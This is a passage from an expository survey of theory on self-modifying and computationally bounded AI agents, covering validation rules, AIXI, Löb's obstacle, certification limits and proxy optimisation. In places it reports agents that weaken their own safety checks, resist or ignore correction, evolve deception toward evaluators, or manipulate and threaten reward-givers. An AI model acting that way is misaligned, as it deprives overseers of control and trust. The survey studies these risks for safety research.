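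Changing the machine can make a class of rules unlearnable even when its VC dimension is finite. The threshold rules from earlier have a VC dimension of 1, but a machine with 1,000 internal states can't distinguish more than 1,000 thresholds.

Wang and colleagues prove that the VC dimension actually grows without limit only for agents whose utility includes a reward for capacity itself, and only if a suitable enlargement is always available. Without this reward, the polynomial agent with 20 examples gains nothing by going beyond degree 19. A steady supply of noisy examples could also keep the VC dimension growing. If the agent keeps all its examples and refits them, a higher degree lets it fit the larger collection of coin flips better.

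Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, modern neural networks often predict far better than worst-case bounds would suggest. Polynomials of unlimited degree also have a weaker textbook guarantee, where the number of examples needed depends on the polynomial the learner has to match. The learner achieves it by accepting a higher degree only if the fit improves enough to justify it. An agent without a cap can therefore avoid overfitting, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.

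### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the agent on the safe side of the boundary. It uses a second set of examples, the validation set, which plays no part in training. The agent accepts a change only if it passes two tests:

- Capacity: the new class lies inside a fixed pool of predictors with VC dimension at most K(m), a cap that may depend on the number m of training examples.
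- Validation: the new predictor's error on the validation set is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε_V + τ.

Here ε_V is a margin of error chosen so that, with high probability, every predictor in the pool has a validation error within ε_V of its true error, and τ is the real improvement the designers require from each change. The initial class must also lie inside the pool.

Suppose ε_V is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. A predictor with a validation error of 20% can then be replaced only by one with a validation error of 15% or less. The old true error is at least 18% and the new one at most 17%, so the change lowers the true error by at least one point.

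This rule lets an agent that knows its own error avoid switching to a worse policy, and the capacity test supplies the accurate error bound it needs. Because the bound holds for all predictors in the pool at once, the agent can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes without increasing the probability that the guarantee fails. So if both tests remain in force, the true error never rises, however many changes the agent makes.

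The number of accepted changes is limited too. If the true error starts at 20% and the best predictor in the pool has an error of 5%, the agent can make at most 15 changes that each remove a full percentage point. The final predictor's error is also within the usual PAC margin of the best in its own class. It may not come close to the best in the whole pool, because the agent may never reach the class that contains that predictor.

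The rule needs many validation examples and can reject real improvements. By the formula above, a margin of 2 points requires about 32,500 validation examples times a constant when K = 10, and 257,500 times the same constant when K = 100. With these margins, the rule can reject a change whose true improvement is almost 9 points, because the sample may make the old predictor look 2 points better than it is and the new one 2 points worse.

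The guarantee depends on independent examples from one fixed distribution. An agent's actions may change that distribution, for instance when fraudsters adapt to a new fraud detector. The designers must also fix the pool and both thresholds before they look at the validation set, and they need a way to calculate an upper limit on the capacity of everything the agent might become. If an agent changes several parts of itself at once, limiting the capacity of each part separately may not limit the capacity of the whole. Wang and colleagues regard finding usable limits as the main practical problem.

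Finally, the agent must not be able to weaken the rule. Removing the capacity test might well raise the agent's utility. The designers can enforce the rule from outside, or require that every change to the rule preserves the cap. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully solve this problem.

### Learning well and wanting the right thing

Theorem 7 allows the successors of a nearly optimal agent to deteriorate, as measured by the value of everything the agent will do. The Two-Gate rule makes each successor at least as good as the last, but only as measured by its error in predicting labels.

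Suppose the labels record which answers customers liked. Each accepted change then makes the agent better at predicting what customers like, including flattering falsehoods. The rule includes no test of whether popularity is a good measure of what the designers want. It also doesn't restrict the agent's utility function, which still determines which permitted changes the agent prefers. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does protect the utility function, but it assumes that the agent needs no data to judge a change.

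### From lost learnability to lost correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) turn their result into a safety argument in another paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any permitted sequence of changes, it can still take in new human information and adjust its decisions accordingly. An agent may lose this ability without any wish to resist. It still behaves well on familiar tests, but corrections no longer have much effect, a condition they call structural incorrigibility.

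The argument treats corrections as data that people can supply only in limited amounts. An agent whose capacity grows much faster than this supply can learn each correction as an isolated exception. For example, a polynomial of degree 999 can match 20 corrected labels and keep its old answers at 980 other inputs. A polynomial of degree 9 divides the inputs into at most ten intervals, each with a single label, so a correction usually changes its answers to neighbouring inputs too.

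This part of the argument follows the theorem closely, but it shows only that a high-capacity agent could treat corrections as exceptions. Whether it does depends on how it learns, and large neural networks often generalise from few examples.

Much of the paper is about other failures: the agent might discard concepts it needs to understand a correction, give corrections less weight in its updates, or refuse changes that would make it easier to teach. Theorem 1 doesn't support these parts, and by its standard, discarding concepts can even make learning easier. Suppose an agent shrinks its class to a single predictor. The class has VC dimension 0 and is perfectly PAC learnable, because the agent always returns the best predictor in it, but no correction can change the agent's answers. PAC learnability compares an agent only with the best predictor it can still express, so a cap on capacity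 can't preserve teachability by itself. Wang and colleagues also propose a test that rejects any change that leaves the agent too unresponsive to correction, but they have no theorem about it.

They also suggest that agents will tend to make themselves less teachable if corrections lower their expected utility. This applies Omohundro's argument about goal preservation to learning, and the statistics add nothing to it.

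A small experiment compares a classifier that stops training at a fixed step mass of 2.40 with one that continues to 5.76. Both then receive the same batch of corrections.

| Measure | Stopped at 2.40 | Continued to 5.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before correction | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy gained from corrections | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
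| Gain per unit of change in parameters | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

The differences go in the direction Wang and colleagues predict, but all of them are smaller than the spreads. The class of predictors stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test growing capacity. Neither classifier modified itself. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a toy illustration. They cite better evidence that the danger is real, from research showing that ordinary neural networks can lose the ability to learn from new data after long training.

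The proposal to measure responsiveness directly doesn't depend on the theorem. Testers would give the agent a fixed batch of corrections and check whether its behaviour also improves on related cases outside the batch. This could reveal an agent that ignores corrections or learns them as exceptions, which a test of present behaviour wouldn't reveal. Preserving the ability to learn may reduce performance somewhat, which Wang and colleagues accept for high-stakes systems. It also leaves the agent open to harmful teaching, for example by someone who tampers with its training tasks.

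### Lineages of self-designing AIs

In the models described so far, the agent judges its own changes. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026), people choose among successors instead. Each AI program designs its descendants, with probabilities that depend on its code. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its descendants. The programs form an endless tree, because a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

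The model adapts the mathematics of natural selection. If organisms reproduce without mutation, their average fitness can't fall. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3. In the next generation, a quarter has fitness 1 and three quarters have fitness 3, so the average rises from 2 to 2.5. With self-designing programs, however, average fitness can fall. If each program has only one possible descendant and each descendant is less fit than its parent, average fitness falls forever.

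In the long run, a program's success depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B and all its descendants have fitness 2. A's lineage leads 3 to 2 after one generation, but B's leads 1,024 to 3 after ten. Harris calls this long-run growth rate the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

Fitness converges to the highest reachable level, f*, under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and each program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has reached, even if its other descendants are worse.

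Suppose, for example, that η = 0.1 and f* = 2. Among the locked programs with fitness above 1.9, some lineage grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Its programs with fitness of 1.9 or less grow by at most that factor, and its fitter programs lose a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, which leaves a factor of at most 1.8. The locked group therefore eventually makes up almost the whole population. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2, so almost all programs end up with fitness close to 2.

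People care about a program's utility, which its fitness may predict only roughly. Harris writes μ(f) for the average utility of programs with fitness f, and assumes that the population's utility is the average over its programs, weighted by their shares. By Theorem 7.1, if the two conditions hold and μ is continuous from 0 to f*, expected utility converges to μ(f*). Continuity ensures that programs with nearly the highest fitness have average utility close to μ(f*). It also bounds μ on this closed interval, so the effect of unfit programs on expected utility vanishes as their share does.

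The limit can still be bad. Suppose μ(f) = f(2 − f), so that average utility rises to 1 at fitness 1 and falls beyond it. If f* = 3, expected utility converges to −3. The theorem guarantees convergence, but whether people like the limit depends on how they assigned fitness.

If fitness has no upper limit, expected utility need not settle at a value typical of very fit programs. Harris describes a main line in which each program is vastly fitter than the one before. In this example, 10% of each program's offspring are locked copies, 1% continue the main line and 89% have fitness zero. The newest main-line program has so many offspring that they outnumber all earlier lineages together. About 89% of the population therefore has fitness zero in every late generation, even as average fitness grows without limit. If useless programs have a utility of −1 and very fit ones a utility of 1, expected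 utility stays near −0.78. If even one program with fitness zero would be a catastrophe, a small share of them is too many. Harris tentatively concludes that people should keep fitness bounded.

He also shows how selection can favour deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving its evaluators, and programs pass on the two traits independently. Under the same conditions as before, both traits converge to their highest reachable levels, even if deception adds little to fitness. For example, if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, an average fitness of 10.9 requires deception to contribute at least 0.9 on average. The result depends on the traits being independent. If programs had to give up some capability to deceive better, they might not maximise either trait.

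Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance instead of human judgement. Programs could still exploit flaws in the objective tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. His model leaves out communication and strategy, so programs in it can't cooperate with each other or adapt their designs to what people do. It also assumes that people keep control of the computing power.

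## Agents that cannot compute everything their beliefs imply

An agent with an accurate picture of the world and the right utility function can still choose badly if it can't work out what they imply. In the theorems of Everitt and colleagues and of Tětek and colleagues, the agent knows each policy's value exactly or within a fixed error, however long the calculation would take. When computation is limited, the agent may be unable to find the best action or predict what its successor will do, and its designers may be unable to check whether a program is safe.

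### AIXI and the world it can't belong to

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At the start, AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates its observations and rewards. It gives each program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. After each observation, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the programs that remain.

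An agent with this belief learns quickly. If the true environment is a deterministic 20-bit program, the observations AIXI receives always have a joint probability of at least 2⁻²⁰ under its belief. AIXI can therefore assign the actual next observation a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

No computer can run AIXI, because its exact beliefs depend on which programs will ever produce another output. A program that has produced nothing for a billion steps may produce output at the next step or never. Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Any proposed procedure fails on a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the result. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody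 can tell when it has settled.

This also means that AIXI can't represent a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses are all computable and such a world isn't. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game who can hold the entire game in mind and never has to think about their own brain. A real machine is embedded, meaning that it is part of its world, smaller than that world and made of the same kind of material. A computer with a gigabyte of memory can't store an exact description of a world that includes that gigabyte and much else. The true environment is then not among its hypotheses, so guarantees like the limit of 20 bad predictions no longer apply.

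### Treating one's own actions as part of the world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct repair, an agent called "joint AIXI." This agent uses one universal belief for the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if a single program generated both.

They prove that this belief can fail in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the agent's latest action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of the repetition, and the probability it gives to the correct observation falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. If that level is 0.9, the joint probability of the true observations is below 0.00003 after 100 such occasions, and it tends to zero. Under ordinary AIXI's belief, it would stay above a fixed positive number.

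The problem arises because universal beliefs set aside some probability for the sequence ending. For example, the next observation might be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.1, with 0.3 left for no observation. Rescaling the first two probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this rescaling, the agent learns every deterministic environment whatever actions it takes. So joint AIXI's mistake in the trivial environment was to expect the sequence to end, not to keep expecting a wrong observation.

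The failure may never occur in practice, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions and joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments, or whether rescaling helps when the environment involves chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that joint AIXI is probably still too hard to compute to belong to its own hypothesis class.

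Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, developed by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about what such machines will do and answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. The agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can represent a world that contains agents like itself. A computer can also approximate the agent better and better over time. But the model doesn't limit how much computation the agent can use, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat its own self-improvement.

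### AIXItl

Hutter also describes a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl has a limit of t computing steps per cycle for each program it considers, where a cycle is one action and one observation. It also has a limit of l bits on the length of programs and another, l_P, on the length of proofs. In each cycle, a candidate program proposes an action and states a number w, its claim about how much reward it would earn if it stayed in charge. The agent works as follows:

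1. It goes through every string of l_P bits and looks for proofs that a program never overrates itself. This means that, after every possible history, the claim w is no higher than the reward AIXI's belief would predict for that program.
2. It keeps the programs with such a proof that are at most l bits long.
3. In each cycle, it runs all of these for up to t steps. If a program runs out of time, its claim counts as zero.
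4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receives an observation and repeats step 3.

Each cycle takes about 2ˡ·t steps. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, and t is a million, each cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years for one action. The initial proof search takes about l_P²·2^(l_P) steps, which is usually even more, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program runs on the machine it is designed for, whereas AIXItl needs a far faster machine than the programs it is compared with.

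Hutter proves in Theorem 14 that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof. The theorem compares programs by the reward they claim, not the reward they would earn. If program A would earn 90 but can justify a claim of only 20, and program B would earn 50 and claims 45, AIXItl follows B. The comparison excludes programs without a short enough proof, however good they are.

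Valid claims don't guarantee the total reward either, because the program in charge can change in every cycle. Suppose, in an example that isn't from Hutter's work, that program B claims 45 and takes charge, but in the next cycle it runs short of time and can claim only 5. Program C then claims 10, takes over and earns exactly 10. Both programs' claims were valid in both cycles, yet the agent earns far less than the 45 that B would have earned if it had stayed in charge. Hutter also points out that one program may steer the world into a situation that only it can handle, which is a problem when another takes over, as when one chess player has to take over another's game.

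### Which safety conclusions survive

The proof requirement prevents a program from taking control by exaggerating its own worth. In every cycle, the winning claim is a true lower limit, according to AIXI's belief, on what the winning program would earn if it stayed in charge. If that belief is wrong about the actual environment, the claim can be wrong too.

The theorem that a perfect maximiser's successors do as well as the original doesn't carry over, because AIXItl isn't a perfect maximiser. The weaker bounds for ε-optimisers don't apply either, because nobody knows an ε for AIXItl. Hutter shows that provable claims can come arbitrarily close to the best attainable value as the limits on time and length increase. But he notes that the approximation isn't uniform over cycles, so limits that suffice for one cycle may not suffice for a later one.

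AIXItl also inherits AIXI's goal of maximizing reward. Hutter writes that sufficiently intelligent agents may raise their reward by manipulating or threatening the people who give it. A program that did this could truthfully claim a high reward. He expects AIXI to refrain from tampering directly with its reward signal if tampering would endanger its long-term survival, but he gives no proof.

### Trusting a successor one can't predict

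Everitt and colleagues' perfect maximiser judges a successor by what it would do after every observation. A limited agent can't do this for a successor more capable than itself, just as a chess programmer can't predict every move of a program that plays better than she does. She may still have good reason to believe that it will win. *Embedded Agency* describes the general task as trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without predicting its actions, and notes that standard decision theory doesn't allow for such trust because it assumes that agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

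Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to model such trust in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent design "tiles" if agents of that design are willing to build successors of the same design. The paper's agent acts only after proving that the action is safe.

Suppose agent A₀ reasons from a set of axioms T and considers building A₁, which would also act only on proofs from T. A₀ can't foresee A₁'s actions, but it can try to argue that they will all be safe because T will have proved each of them safe. This argument requires A₀ to prove within T that whatever T proves about safety is true.

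By Löb's theorem, an agent A₀ that reasons from a consistent set of axioms T cannot prove that everything T proves is true. Under the theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ. Suppose φ is the statement that a certain disastrous action is safe. If A₀ could prove that φ is true whenever T proves it, T would prove that the disastrous action is safe. If A₀ could do this for every statement, T would also prove that 0 = 1.

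The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ":

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves that it does, since a proof can be checked mechanically. Combining this with what ψ says, T proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
2. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 1, this gives "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is ψ.
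3. So T proves ψ, and therefore also proves that it does. By ψ, it proves φ.

An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons from T₃ can build one that uses T₂, which can build one that uses T₁, which can build one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve any successor that uses T₀ or anything stronger. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ instead of T₃ only delays this by 997 generations. Each successor can prove less than the one before it, so it has to reject more safe actions, though it is no less safe. An agent that doesn't require proof avoids this obstacle, but its errors can accumulate, as they can for nearly optimal agents.

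Löb's theorem can lead an agent to choose badly even in a single decision. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that wants only money and can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof that if it takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. If such a proof exists, the agent takes the five, which makes the statement true, because "if it takes the ten, it gets $0" counts as true when it doesn't take the ten. The agent can prove that the statement is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. An agent with enough time to search therefore takes the five, while one that has to stop before finding the proof takes the ten.

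### Ways round the obstacle

One of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proposals is parametric polymorphism, in which the agent aims only to keep the world safe for at least κ more steps, where κ is a fixed number that it never learns. A comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent can always build another of its kind, but thinks its successors may reason inconsistently after step κ. The agent accepts this because its goal doesn't cover later steps, but designers who want safety indefinitely do care about those steps.

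Designers could also restrict the successor. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the successor may think but not act, so the original agent only has to accept particular judgements, which is easier than approving all possible judgements in advance. However, a faster successor loses some of its advantage because it has to wait for the slower original agent to act. Similarly, a machine that modifies itself might be allowed to rewrite only certain parts of its code.

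Another approach changes the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem requires an agent that believes whatever its logic proves, draws simple consequences and knows what it believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two that remain consistent.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't by itself avoid Löb's theorem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for agents that can search only for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two such agents will both cooperate in the Prisoners' Dilemma if each cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will, even if their programs differ.

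In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probabilistic reasoning. They credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. They assume that reward depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any self-modifying policy, some fixed policy behaves identically and so earns the same reward, which means the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

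Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance doesn't have to trust anyone. In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability q, it expects 10q dollars from green and 5(1 − q) from red, so it presses red whenever q is below one third. This agent would gain from forcing itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if such coordination failures are ruled out, but they admit that the proof depends mostly on this assumption.

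They therefore also study weaker assumptions, including one that the agent expects its later choices to be the best available. A limited agent can't know this exactly. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal note, argues that if the assumption is off by at most ε, no self-modification looks better by more than ε. The error doesn't grow, but it disappears only if the agent's knowledge of its own choices keeps improving.

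*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an agent approximately trust its successor for a fixed number of steps. This trust doesn't require a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound, but it provides no guarantee after those steps.

### Logical induction

To trust a successor without proof, an agent needs sensible probabilities for statements it can't yet prove. Standard probability theory doesn't provide them, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes using a market to set them.

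The logical induction criterion treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. For each mathematical statement, the market trades a share that is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the statement that day. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The traders are computer programs whose running time grows no faster than some power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth values that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The criterion requires that no trader exploits the market.

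Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It simulates more and more traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches each day for prices at which their combined orders make almost no profit. The algorithm often assigns accurate probabilities to statements before they can be proved. If a short program can list infinitely many theorems, the market's prices for them approach 1 as fast as the program can list them, even if proving them would take far longer. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in a sequence of distant digits of π, the market's probability that the next one is 7 approaches 10%.

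The criterion also leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose the agent prices a statement at 60 cents today but expects to price it at 80 cents next week. A trader can buy today and sell next week for an expected gain of 20 cents. If such opportunities kept coming, the trader could exploit the market, so they must eventually disappear. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, roughly, that if the agent supposes it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives the statement a probability of at least about 90%. The error tends to zero as n grows. The agent doesn't prove that its future reasoning is sound, so Löb's theorem poses no obstacle.

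But the criterion doesn't limit the error on any particular day. If the agent underprices statements by 20 cents on 50 occasions, a trader gains 10 dollars, and a finite gain doesn't count as exploitation. The market would still meet the criterion if the prices on the first million days were replaced with random numbers, because traders could gain only a finite amount from the change. An agent deciding on day 1,000 whether to build a successor therefore has no bound on how far its trust may be misplaced. The theorem also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs still has to establish that the successor will use them to pursue the same goal.

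### Why no procedure can clear every safe program

Designers might examine the code of an agent's successor before it runs, instead of asking the agent to trust its successor. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper with two lists of rules, one for programs to allow and one for programs to refuse. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, but every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

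Suppose programs are forbidden to open a safe, and some programs run another computation and open the safe if that computation ever stops. A gatekeeper that could recognise every such program that never opens the safe could also recognise every computation that never stops, which is impossible. One such program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It obeys the rule exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove since the eighteenth century.

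Pérez-Acle shows that what evidence can establish depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

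If a program eventually opens the safe, someone who watches it for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can show that a program will never open it. Even a leak of the secret can be impossible to confirm. If a program publishes a report for one value of the secret and has so far published nothing for the other, an observer can't tell whether it will never publish in the second case or is only slow.

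One can also construct a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program searches for evidence that would clear it under the rulebook, and opens the safe if it finds any. A rulebook that never clears an unsafe program can't clear this one, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is harmless. It is only slightly longer than the program that checks the rulebook's conditions. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was fewer than 1,000 characters longer than its checker.

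### What limits on time and memory buy

If the rule covers only the first T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. No method is much faster in the worst case. Consider a program that runs a given checker on its own code, then opens the safe if the checker clears it and does nothing otherwise. If the checker answers well before step T, its answer is wrong. So any checker that is always right needs about T steps for some programs, whether it runs them or only reads their code.

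Limited memory also makes safety decidable, because a machine with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ possible states. After 2ᵐ steps it must have repeated a state, and from then on it loops. But with m = 100, an always-correct checker may need about 10³⁰ steps, and it needs at least roughly as much memory as the machine it checks.

These are worst cases, and most programs are not written to defeat their checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test missed none of any length. This is weak evidence that testing would work on a capable agent's successor, which would not be a randomly chosen program. The chain of policies that behaves perfectly for 917 steps would pass a 900-step test.

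### Machines that are certain to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply to earlier arguments that alignment is undecidable. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is aligned, but argue that designers don't have to build arbitrary programs. Designers can instead combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties, including that the system always stops.

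The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* gives the example of a neural network with a fixed number of layers. The network performs a fixed amount of computation and takes an input of L bits, so a tester can try all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" program approve or reject each output. With L = 64, or eight typed characters, this takes 585 years at a billion inputs per second. Running the judge each time the network is used, and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one, takes much less computation.

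The guarantee can fail when an agent calls the network in a loop. The judge has approved only single outputs, not everything the agent may do with them, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. The agent's alignment is then decidable in principle, but an agent that receives 64 bits at each of ten steps has 2⁶⁴⁰ possible input sequences, too many to check one by one.

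Melo and colleagues also claim that a guarantee of stopping makes other properties decidable, but this is true only if the inputs are limited too. For example, a program could receive a number n, run some other computation for n steps, and open the safe if that computation has stopped by then. This program stops on every input, but whether any n makes it open the safe depends on whether the other computation ever stops, which is undecidable in general.

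Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned. A program that causes harm and then stops meets their condition. Their filter is also only as good as the judge, and they assume that somebody has already written one that captures what people want.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work if it doesn't have to recognise every safe program. It needs a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and no forbidden one. Some existing systems work this way. The Linux kernel runs certain extensions only if a built-in checker can prove them safe, and proof-carrying code comes with a proof that the recipient's machine can verify. Like AIXItl, both reject some good programs because nobody has supplied the right proof. The simplest such list for safety admits only machines without the forbidden action. In a complete survey of small finite machines, it covered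 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five.

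## Limited optimisers pursuing an imperfect goal

Limits on computation, data or accuracy usually make an agent less useful to its designers. If the agent has the wrong goal, though, the same limits can protect the designers, because a weak agent does less damage than a strong one pursuing the same goal. Several theorems describe what happens as an agent optimises a proxy goal harder. They formalise Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

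### A goal that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want to increase. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot receives a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world little by little, pushing the proxy towards its highest possible value.

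Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers have the robot maximise the sum of those two as a proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the robot shifts resources, utility can rise to its maximum of 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy is then 10 and can still rise to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. At that point utility is also 14.1, below the 16 it started at.

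By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes, and improve its score.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which this can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must lie within a bounded region, which means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes utility below any given level. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed 0, and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). Utility starts at −2, when both attributes are 0. If the robot counts only x, utility falls to −148 by the time x reaches 5 and to −22,026 by the time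 x reaches 10. If utility were x + y, each unit gained in x would make up for a unit lost in y, and the robot could continue forever without doing harm. The damage occurs because people value each further gain in an attribute less and mind each further loss more.

A robot with an incomplete proxy can still do good if it stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a robot that wastes nothing, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. If the proxy covers the attributes on which a unit of resources currently adds the most utility, small steps raise utility. On the platform, a unit spent on revenue or engagement at first adds seven times as much utility as one spent on diversity or well-being. This advantage disappears when all four reach 5, and the designers should then stop the robot or give it a new proxy. The plan works only if the robot accepts the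 new proxy and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. If the robot can waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

Another case is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute as it found it. Its gains are then real, but it has to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed for it.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses proxies such as test scores for education and step counts for health. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the earlier model insightful but too narrow, because it covers only proxies that completely ignore an attribute. A proxy can also depend on everything people care about but simplify how the parts combine. Cross and colleagues prove results about this kind of proxy and two others.

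### Optimisation power

In their model, researchers train an agent and check that its value function g is close enough to people's value function f. They then let the agent optimise the world. Each state x of the world starts with some default probability p(x) above zero. An optimiser with power k turns these into new probabilities, and it must satisfy four conditions:

- At k = 0, the probabilities stay at their defaults.
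- Raising k never lowers the expected value of g.
- As k grows without limit, the probability that g exceeds any given level below its maximum tends to 1.
- As k grows without limit, the expected value of g tends to its maximum.

The last two conditions are equivalent if g is bounded. If g is unbounded, an agent could meet the fourth condition but not the third by making worthless states almost certain and giving a tiny probability to ever more valuable ones. The Boltzmann optimiser, which gives each state a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(k·g(x)), meets all four conditions. So does an optimiser that picks one of the top-rated states whenever k is above zero.

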